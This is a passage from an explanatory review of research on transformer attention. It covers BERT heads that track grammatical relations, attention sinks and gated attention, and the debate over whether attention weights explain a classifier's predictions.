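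On noun modifiers, the best head does no better than a baseline that always picks the next word. Without that baseline, the head's 70 percent would look like knowledge of grammar. The best head for subjects beats its baseline only modestly, although the link between subject and verb is central to almost every sentence. Psychologists have studied how readers retrieve a subject when they reach its verb, so this relation also allows a comparison with people. The last row shows that no head is good at relations in general, so Clark and colleagues do not claim that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

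One head, the tenth in layer 4, was best at four relations: noun modifiers, adjectives, and two kinds of auxiliary verb. In all four, the parent usually comes soon after the word. The head does more than attend to the next word, since it found the parent of 82.5 percent of passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was quickly sold", compared with 40.5 percent for the baseline. One could describe it as attending to the upcoming word that the current word belongs to. Grammar books have no name for this group of relations, though grouping them would be useful for predicting a hidden word.

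In "the company's profits", the annotators link "company" to "profits", but another head attended to "profits" from the "'s". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, and they take such differences from the annotation as a sign that the behaviour was learned from text, not copied from a human design. The difference is also only weak evidence against the head, because linguists themselves have no universally agreed set of syntactic relations, as Boleda (2025) points out in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*.

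A head could also score very well on direct objects by attending from every noun to the nearest verb before it, because the score covers only words that are direct objects. This rule differs from grammar in sentences like "She gave the man who was sleeping a book", where the parent of "book" is "gave" but the nearest verb before it is "sleeping". Clark and colleagues compared their heads only with fixed distances, and they did not split the attention scores into features. They showed that one head's attention predicts direct objects well, but not whether the head computes that attention from the category of direct object.

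### Expressions that refer to the same thing

Dependency links stay within a sentence. Coreference links an expression to an earlier one for the same person or thing, such as "she" to "the chef", and often covers a longer distance. Clark and colleagues measured how often a head attended most from one expression to an earlier one with the same referent:

| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
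|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest expression | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Rule-based system | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Best BERT head | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

The rule-based system looks first for identical wording, then for the same main word, then for agreement in number, gender and person. One head came within four points of that system's score. On ordinary nouns, the head beat word matching by 18 points, and Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because it can link synonyms. Position and word repetition don't explain that lead, so this head is better evidence of attention to meaning than most of the syntactic heads.

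### Combining all the heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a fair measure of BERT's syntax should combine them. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to do this. It estimates the probability that word i is the parent of word j from the attention between them in both directions:

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ (wₖ aᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ + uₖ aⱼᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Here the attention weights come from head k, and the probe learns two numbers, wₖ and uₖ, for each head. In a fuller version, these numbers depend on the two words, which the probe receives as vectors from a separate, older method called GloVe. It can then rely on the determiner head when one of the words is "the". The usual measure of success is the attachment score, the percentage of words for which the probe finds the correct parent:

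| What the probe receives | Attachment score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the next word) | 26 |
| Word vectors and attention from BERT with mostly random weights | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| Word vectors and BERT's attention | 77 |

The score of 30 shows that the probe could not have reached 77 by learning English syntax from the word vectors alone. A stronger baseline is the 58 scored by a probe given only the two words and the distance between them. A probe given only attention scores just three points higher than that, while one given both attention and word vectors does much better than either. However, the probe learned how to weight the heads from correct parses, and the experiment doesn't show that BERT combines them in a similar way.

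### Choosing the best of 144

Each head in the first table scored highest among 144 candidates, and picking the best of that many tends to overstate its accuracy. Luck alone can't explain the large gaps. If every head had a true accuracy of 40 percent and the researchers tested them on 1,000 direct objects, the luckiest of the 144 would score about 44 percent, far below 86.8. Luck could easily explain the lead of 0.2 points on noun modifiers.

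The heads might also differ in ways unrelated to grammar, so that one of them happens to suit each relation. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* by picking the best head for each relation in the same way, both in a larger BERT with 384 heads and in a copy with random weights. The best head for objects found 86.4 percent of them in the trained model and 12.9 percent in the random copy. For determiners, the figures were 96.3 and 12.6 percent.

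A random head is a weak baseline because it has no strong preference for any position. Compared with the best fixed distance, the trained model's lead was again large for objects but only about five points for adjectives and adverbs. Still, Htut and colleagues found the same strong and weak relations using a different model and a different collection of sentences, which is reassuring.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, raise a different problem with averages. A head's average over a thousand sentences can be high because of a few in which it attends very strongly to, say, subjects. They therefore divided the average attention a head gives to the relevant tokens by the average it gives to all tokens, and used a significance test to check whether this ratio reliably exceeded three. One head that would have passed on its average failed the test. Very few results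 were borderline, so luck is again an unlikely explanation for most of the heads that passed.

Across four versions of BERT, each trained further for a different task, about 71 percent of the heads that passed a test for a grammatical relation also passed as "local" heads, which favour tokens at most two places away. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, so the overlap does not show whether these heads follow grammar or position. Attention between more distant words can distinguish the two. In an example that Boleda reproduces from Clark and colleagues, a head attends sharply from "its" to "plant" across five other tokens, which a local head would not do.

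### Whole trees and phrases

Htut and colleagues conclude that some heads in BERT specialise in single grammatical relations, but that none parses whole sentences well. They treated each head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words, then found the tree with the greatest total strength. Even when they told the method which word was the root, the trees from the best heads were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that always links neighbouring words in a chain. They add that attention weights may reveal little of the syntactic knowledge that other methods find in BERT's vectors.

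Tests on phrases gave a similar result. Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, tested whether heads group words into phrases such as "the young chef" and "cooked fresh pasta". The method assumes that neighbouring words in the same phrase attend to similar places. It measures how much each word's attention differs from the next word's, splits the sentence where the difference is greatest, and repeats this within each part. The best head scored 39.47 on a standard measure, almost the same as the 39.46 scored by a baseline that splits off one word at a time from the left.

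That near-tie probably makes the heads look worse than they are, because the method also adds a preference for splits near the start of a sentence, which pushes every head's tree towards the baseline. The heads did better on some kinds of phrase. The best head for noun phrases recovered 46 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for the baseline, and the best head for adverb phrases recovered 65 percent, compared with 38 percent. No head beat the baseline on verb phrases. Since Luo chose the best head separately for each kind, these results again come from several specialised heads.

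### Removing heads from translation models

These scores don't show that a model needs its grammatical heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) provides early causal evidence from models that translate English into other languages. The part of the model that reads the English sentence has 48 heads. The researchers gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate, so that the model could shut off the heads that contributed least. With 10 of the 48 heads left, an English-Russian model lost just 0.15 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality on which the full model scored about 30.

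The last heads to be removed were mostly those that attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads started to follow grammatical relations too. Training apparently preserved this function by moving it to another head when necessary. This is good evidence that grammatical relations are useful for translation, but purely positional heads also remained, which shows that a head can be worth keeping without a grammatical role.

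How well a model's heads follow grammatical relations also depends on its training text. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head attended from verbs to their subjects 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent in a model trained on a standard translation collection. Voita and colleagues suspect that the greater variety of subjects in the subtitles explains the difference. About 91 percent of subjects in the standard collection are in the third person, but more than half of those in the subtitles are "I", "we" or "you". English uses "go" after "I", "you" and "they", but Russian needs a different form for each, so finding the subject is more useful to a model that translates dialogue.

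Luo's results from removing heads are less consistent. In a BERT model trained to recognise duplicate questions, removing the seven heads per layer that best captured phrase structure lowered accuracy by over ten points more than removing the seven worst. In RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer, removing up to six of the worst heads per layer hurt performance more than removing the same number of the best.

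### Grammatical attention during training

Removing a head from a finished model can't show whether the model needed that head to learn grammar. The head could be left over from an early stage of training, and the model could do badly without it only because other parts have since adapted to it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, addressed this by intervening while BERT was learning.

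They first measured, at many points in training, how often the best attention head for each grammatical relation picked out a word's parent. The score rose abruptly at about the same time in each of three runs, as the model's predictions of hidden words also improved sharply. Shortly afterwards, the model's score jumped on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The order suggests that grammatical attention makes grammatical judgements possible, but many other things in the model change during the same period.

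To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(x, y), summed over all pairs of linked words x and y

Here γ(x, y) is the largest attention weight that any head gives from x to y, plus the largest from y to x. A positive λ discourages attention between linked words, and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 training steps, the averages over three runs were:

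| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging this attention during training harmed both prediction and grammar, which is stronger evidence than any result from removing parts of a finished model. Chen and colleagues call the attention necessary for grammatical abilities. That seems slightly too strong, because the model without it still chose correctly in 67 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. Linked words are often adjacent, so the penalty also reduces attention between many neighbouring words, and some of the damage may come from losing nearby context.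 Penalising the same amount of attention between neighbouring words that are not linked would help to separate the two effects.

Encouraging grammatical attention did not improve grammar and made predictions much worse. A model seems to benefit from only about as much of this attention as it develops in ordinary training. If it needs only a certain amount, differences above that level would not matter, which may explain why models with more grammatical attention were no better at their task in the ordinary runs.

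The last row of the table suggests that grammatical attention can hinder learning. When the researchers briefly discouraged it at the start of training, the model learned to predict slightly better, and its grammatical attention then appeared sooner and more strongly. Chen and colleagues propose that patterns simple enough for people to recognise can crowd out more useful ones early in training. The improvement in prediction faded with longer training. If the suppression lasted too long, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened.

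### Heads shared by different constructions

Newer studies examine models that write text from left to right, and they intervene more precisely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, started from pairs such as these:

- "The man knows who the teacher liked"
- "The man knows that the teacher liked"

A full stop can follow the first, because "who" is already the object of "liked". The second still needs an object, such as "her". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. The same relation occurs in many constructions, such as "It was the man that the boss scared", where the filler is "the man".

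Kumon and Yanaka patched the output of each head from one sentence of a pair into the other, mainly in Pythia 1B, a small open model. In all seven constructions they tested, the same three middle-layer heads had large effects. Sentences about capital cities, with the related words a similar distance apart, gave a different pattern. The fillers varied from "who" to ordinary nouns, so these heads can't simply be responding to one word. Unlike the evidence from the 2019 studies, this suggests that the effect depends on a grammatical category that covers different words.

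The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Its accuracy on sentences with gaps rose or stayed the same, including on kinds of gap that were missing from their own examples. The model also improved on subject-verb agreement in sentences where another phrase separates the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka therefore suggest that the heads help with hierarchical structure more generally, which would make "filler heads" too narrow a name. Since they patched the heads' outputs, it remains unclear why the heads attend where they do.

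Frequency determined how quickly the shared mechanism developed for each construction. Questions inside a sentence, like the first example above, are about 15 times as common in English as sentences like "Who the dancer is listening to is you". The effect of patching the model's vectors had nearly reached its final strength after 4,000 training steps in the common construction, but was still growing after 10,000 in the rare one. The model still learned a single mechanism for both, and a linguist would recognise it.

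Linguists traditionally group together the contexts that allow words like "any" and "ever", such as negations, questions and conditions. For example, "No student has liked any" can start a good sentence, but "The student has liked any" is odd. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts and found that the important components varied from one to another, so this grouping did not show up in the model either. Linguists have long debated whether a single rule covers all these contexts, so there may have been no single rule for the model to learn.

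### The share of attention in syntactic changes

Attention can contribute less than feed-forward blocks to a grammatical task even when several heads matter. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that trained the BERT models, studied how Llama 3 8B rewrites sentences. One task was to turn "The teacher graded the exams" into "The exams were graded by the teacher". The researchers set the output of one head or feed-forward block at a time to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65 percent of the summed effects and attention for 35 percent. Several heads contributed to each kind of change, and none was indispensable.

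Each effect comes from a separate removal, so the sum gives too little credit to heads that can replace each other. Setting an output to zero can also put the model in a state that did not occur in training, which may exaggerate the importance of some blocks. Feed-forward blocks here, as in the Shakespeare model, also depend on the information they receive through attention. For these reasons, the results do not show that attention's contribution is one third. They are still evidence against the idea that one head forms the passive and another forms questions.

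### Word order in translation

Single heads can have a clearer effect on a narrower choice. French usually puts the noun before the adjective ("voiture verte", "car green"), while Dutch puts it after, as English does. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses this difference to separate word order from language. The researchers gave a model a prompt to translate "I saw the green car" into French, ending just before "voiture". They then patched in vectors from a prompt to translate "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word would be "rode" ("red"). In Llama 3 8B, the likeliest next word depended on which layer they patched:

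| First layer with this result | Likeliest next word | What comes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 14 | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| 14 | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and meaning |

At layer 14, the model was about to produce a French adjective where French requires a noun. Its prediction followed the Dutch prompt's word order but was still in French. This example is unusually clear. On average, patching added at most 0.10 to the probability of a word that fit the new order but not the new language, in any of the three models tested. Still, the order generally changed at an earlier layer than the language.

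In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, one head in the relevant layer influenced word order much more than the others. In the smaller mGPT, several heads did. To check whether such a head carries information about word order or about the language itself, the researchers replaced its output during translation into French with its average output during translation into another language. Using the average from Vietnamese, which like French puts the noun before the adjective, had little effect. Using the average from German shifted the prediction towards an adjective without making German words more likely. This shift was small, and it disappeared in Llama and Aya when the original translation was into German.

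Boleda reads such findings as a sign that language models treat much of grammar almost like discrete symbols, with small parts of the network responsible for single grammatical facts. She cites research in which the same components of Gemma 2B handled subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. The translation heads fit that reading only in part. Their outputs were no more alike for languages with the same word order than for languages with different ones, so there is no sign yet of a common "noun first" direction. However, comparing whole outputs could miss a small shared component.

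A simpler possible explanation is that these heads copy word order from an example in the prompt, without representing any rule of French or Dutch. Every prompt included a complete translation, which showed the correct order in the target language. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the words of the example in the wrong order. A head that copies would then favour the wrong order in the new sentence too, while a head that depends on the target language's grammar would not.

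## Attention to tokens that carry no content

When Clark and colleagues scored BERT's grammatical heads, they ignored attention to two special tokens that stand for no word. One marks the start of the input, and the other, the separator, marks the end of each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator. A typical input had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so the separators would have received about 1.6 percent of attention if it had been spread evenly.

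Heads directed more than 90 percent of the attention from each separator to the two separators themselves. If the separator summarised the passage for other positions to draw on, heads should instead attend broadly from it to the words in the passage. The head that links direct objects to their verbs suggests that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. That head attends mostly to the separator from words that aren't nouns, which have no verb to find.

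Clark and colleagues calculated how much BERT's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. Attention to the separator token became high at layer 5, and from that layer onwards, changing it slightly would have very little effect on the error. They suggest that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

### A head with nothing to fetch

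An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. The head can still avoid adding irrelevant information if one token has a key that scores fairly high and a value vector close to zero.

Suppose the object head processes "She cooked fresh pasta" followed by a separator. The separator always scores 5. From "pasta", the verb "cooked" scores 9, and every other score is 0. Each word has a value vector of length 10, and the separator's has length 0.1:

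| | She | cooked | fresh | pasta | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of value vector | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Attention from "fresh" | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 |
| Attention from "pasta" | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.018 |

At "pasta", the head's output has a length of about 9.8 and consists almost entirely of information about "cooked". At "fresh", the output's length is at most 0.36, so the head does almost nothing. The separator has the same score in both cases and receives most of the attention whenever no other token scores higher.

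BERT's separators do have short vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of what each token contributes to a head's output:

contribution of j to i = ‖ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) ‖

For separators, the attention weight had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the length of f(xⱼ), the value vector of token j after multiplication by the output matrix, so vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The short vectors largely cancelled out the large weights, so separators contributed little.

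This probably also explains Clark and colleagues' result. If the vector f(xⱼ) is short, slightly changing its weight can't change the output much. The two findings are therefore not fully independent evidence.

### What breaks when the first tokens are missing

Models that generate text from left to right have a similar habit, usually with the first token. It became a practical problem for long conversations. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this can ruin a model's predictions as soon as the first tokens drop out. They tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room to store 1,024:

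| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing a text's first tokens with line breaks works almost as well as keeping the original words, so the position of these tokens matters far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues called them attention sinks. They suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later position can attend to them, whereas fewer positions can attend to a token in the middle. Models differ in how much they depend on their sinks, as a similar test showed using perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing the first tokens raised it from 9.59 to 3,360 for Llama 2 7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon 7B.

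A model can't do without sink tokens, even though they contribute almost nothing to the output, because removing one shifts its attention weight to the other tokens. Without the separator in the example, the four words would each receive a weight of 0.25 from "fresh". If their value vectors point in unrelated directions, the output would grow from at most 0.36 to about 5. Every head that had been nearly inactive would then add a mixture of irrelevant words.

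Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this distinction in vision transformers, which use image patches as tokens. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image. Blocking attention to the sink, or giving it an ordinary token's value vector, changed the representation much more. Zeroing the value alone would therefore have made these sinks look useless.

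### When sinks appear in training

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average. Evenly spread attention would give that token about 7 percent in a text of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text. The figure was still 91 percent on random tokens, so sinks don't depend on the text making sense. The figure fell to zero when the text was a single token repeated, because every position then had the same internal vector and nothing distinguished the first token from the rest.

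The researchers also trained small models of about 60 million parameters. Attention sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000, and didn't appear when the models were trained on too little data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink mostly shifted to the second token. When the same token always came second or third, the sink settled there.

In the most informative experiment, researchers gave each head an extra learnable key with a value fixed at zero. Like the separator in the example, this key gave the head somewhere to put attention, but it added nothing to the output. The extra key became a sink in 73 percent of heads, the first token became a sink in none, and the model predicted text as well as before. When the researchers replaced the zero value with a fixed vector of large enough magnitude, attention moved back to the first token.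 Training therefore favours sinks that add little to the output.

Gu and colleagues then removed the need for a sink by replacing the softmax with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights add up to 1. The proportion of heads with a sink fell from 18 to 0.4 percent, but rose to 30 percent when they rescaled the new weights to add up to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, the change without rescaling lowered the proportion from 45 to 2.5 percent and made the model's predictions slightly worse.

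*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a narrower case. If a model must output nothing by default and compute something only when a particular trigger appears, softmax forces at least one head to form a sink. The proof doesn't establish how many heads in a language model have such a task, but the object head's task is at least similar, since it has something to compute only at some words.

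### Gates and altered softmax

The smallest repair changes one term in the softmax. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) attributes it to Miller, who in 2023 proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

If all four words in the example score −5, together they now receive 2.6 percent of the attention, the same as with the separator present, and the rest is not assigned to any token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses a version in which each head learns its own number in place of the 1.

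A gate gives a head more control. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. The head can then attend anywhere and still contribute nothing. They compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
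|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On the output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the output, the same for every text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head could close its own gate based on the current token. A gate on the values depends instead on the token that receives attention, so it can't turn the object head off at "fresh" and on at "pasta". This is the expected result if sinks exist to let heads do nothing.

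The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence that sinks are harmful, because Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to gates letting a head compute things that it otherwise couldn't. On a test of long-text abilities, models with and without the gate did about equally well for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. After the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension, but don't have a full explanation. Alibaba uses the gate in its Qwen3-Next models, according to the conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens, well short of the lengths that some newer models handle.

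Because attention sinks appear or disappear depending on one detail of how attention is calculated, they are unlikely to have a counterpart in people, who can read on when they have nothing to look up.

### Over-mixing and very large activations

The experiments with zero values, altered softmax and gates all support the idea that sinks absorb unneeded attention. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that this is useful because it limits how much attention layers mix information from different positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors at those positions can become too similar to tell apart, and a small change to one token can spread to all the others.

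If so, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and Barbero and colleagues found both patterns. In Llama 3.1, 46 percent of heads in the 8B model gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average, compared with 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Small models that they trained on stretches of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches had many.

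The effect of text length is consistent with both the brake and the resting-place explanations. With 1,000 irrelevant words instead of four, the separator in the example would receive only 13 percent of the attention, so a head needs a stronger sink to do nothing in a long text.

Barbero and colleagues also tested mixing directly in Google's Gemma 7B. When they changed one word, such as "greatest" to "best", the vectors at other positions changed much more if the start marker was missing. This fits their account, but removing the marker may also make the model malfunction. In a small model always trained with a start marker, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A fairer comparison would use a gated model, which can limit mixing without a sink.

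Attention to the start marker can both let a head do almost nothing and reduce how much the model mixes information between tokens. One head in Gemma's first layer illustrates both effects. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head adds little when it attends to the start marker. Because it does this most of the time, it also reduces mixing in the model as a whole. It remains unclear how much training rewards the reduced mixing in its own right.

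A third account starts from the "largest activation" column in the table of gates. In a few tokens, usually including the sink, some entries of the internal vector are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these entries to one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones. Late blocks cancel them near the end of the network. In between, the model rescales each vector to a standard length before using it. For example, the vectors (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, −3, 4) become almost identical, because the first entry is so much larger than the others. The token therefore has nearly the same rescaled vector in every text, which makes it easy to compute a key that always scores high.

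This explains how many models build their sinks, but not why they have them. Sun and colleagues could suppress the large activations and keep the sinks by changing the rescaling. They could also suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values also removed most of the large activations but left much of the sink. The extra keys in Gu and colleagues' experiment became sinks in models that had no large activations. The large activations are best understood as a common way to make a sink.

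### Attention weight and size of contribution

Sinks may also explain some observations from the smaller models. In the model trained on Nietzsche, the copying head attended mostly to the first character when a sentence contained no useful repetition. Some speech heads attended mainly to silence. Both patterns look like sinks, but nobody measured the value vectors, so the speech heads could instead be getting information from the pauses.

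Accounting for the size of what a head passes on can change conclusions about attention even for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's vectors f(x) were shorter for frequent words than for rare ones, while the attention weights showed no such trend. They then used a German-to-English translation model to match German words to English ones. Picking the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8 percent in the best layer. Picking the one with the largest contribution lowered it to 25.0 percent, better than the 28.4 percent of a program designed for the task. Researchers had earlier judged this type of model to be poor at matching words, partly because they looked only at weights.

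In models that answer questions about images, sinks can completely hide a meaningful pattern. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in one layer, sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the size of the attention output. In the four models with sinks and full attention, the most-attended part of the image was never in the target region. With the sinks removed, it was in that region in 16 to 72 percent of images, although the target received no more attention than before. Anyone who had looked only for the most-attended part before the sinks were removed would have concluded that these models ignored the target.

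The same check identifies inactive heads, which do little. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding these heads in 14 models, selecting the heads separately for each text. On average, they could remove more than 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam within 1 percent of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output relative to other heads in the same layer. Checking for attention to the first token missed more than 7 percent of the inactive heads, because a head can also spread its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

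Even a short value vector can affect the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the value vectors of sinks tend to point in the opposite direction to those of other tokens. In the example, the four words still add a total of 0.26 to the output at "fresh". A separator vector of length 0.27 pointing the other way would cancel this, bringing the head closer to doing nothing. This refines the idea of a resting place, because the vector's direction matters as well as its length.

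Some sinks also make a large contribution. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues studied, one group of sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing these values changed the model's final representation substantially. Adding gates to one model removed the other kind of sink but raised the number of this kind from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so the two should not be treated as one problem. Replacing the value of one of these sinks with its counterpart from a different image changed the representation much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value, so most of what these sinks contributed did not depend on the image.

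## Whether attention weights explain a model's answer

A token's attention weight can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output, and attention sinks are an extreme case. This matters most when people use the weights to explain a particular answer. They colour each word of a text by the attention it received and treat the darkest words as the reasons for the answer. For example, if a classifier labels a film review negative and "waste" is the darkest word, they may conclude that "waste" caused the label, even if the word had little effect.

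In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether that conclusion is justified. Most of their evidence came from text classifiers with an older design than the transformer. In these classifiers, a recurrent network reads the text word by word, once in each direction, and produces a vector for each word that can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into an answer. Because they have only one set of attention weights per text, these classifiers should be easier to explain than a transformer with hundreds of heads.

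### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested classifiers of this kind on film reviews, news stories, tweets about drug side effects and hospital records, and on some question-answering tasks. They reasoned that if attention explains the answers, the words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and changing the weights should change the answer.

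They used two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a slight change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score is how much the output changes without the word. They compared each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. These are some of the averages, with ranges where the two possible answers differed:

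| Task | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts: hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News: business or world | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hospital records: diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

For film reviews, attention and gradients rank about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The last column shows results for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its much higher values suggest that the disagreement arises in the recurrent network, which lets every word influence the vectors at other words.

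Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Attention could still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, but τ would not show this.

Next, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had received most of the attention. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the adversarial weights moved the most attention from "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", to "was", and the predicted probability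 that the review was positive remained 0.01.

The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model concluded that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words in the record are enough to establish the diagnosis.

### A worked example

A yes-or-no classifier reduces the weighted sum of word vectors to a single number. Each word therefore affects the answer only through its weight aⱼ and one other number, here called its rating rⱼ:

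p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σⱼ aⱼ rⱼ))

Suppose the model reads "the film was a waste" and the ratings are as follows:

| | the | film | was | a | waste | Weighted sum | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | −1 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −6 | | |
| Trained weights | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −5.3 | 0.005 |
| Alternative weights | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | −5.3 | 0.005 |
| All attention on "was" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0.007 |

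The trained and alternative weights give exactly the same answer because many combinations of five weights produce the same sum. Putting all the attention on "was" changes the sum slightly, but the probability barely changes because it is already so close to zero.

The example works only because "was" has a strongly negative rating, which it can have because the recurrent network has already mixed information from "waste" into its vector. If each vector reflected only its own word, "waste" might have a rating of −6 and the other words 0. The trained weights would then give a probability of 0.015, and moving all the attention to "was" would raise it to 0.5, so a heat map would be a much better guide to that model.

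### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer instead of rearranging their weights. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. In the main version, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. The researchers set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, and compared the result with that of removing a random sentence.

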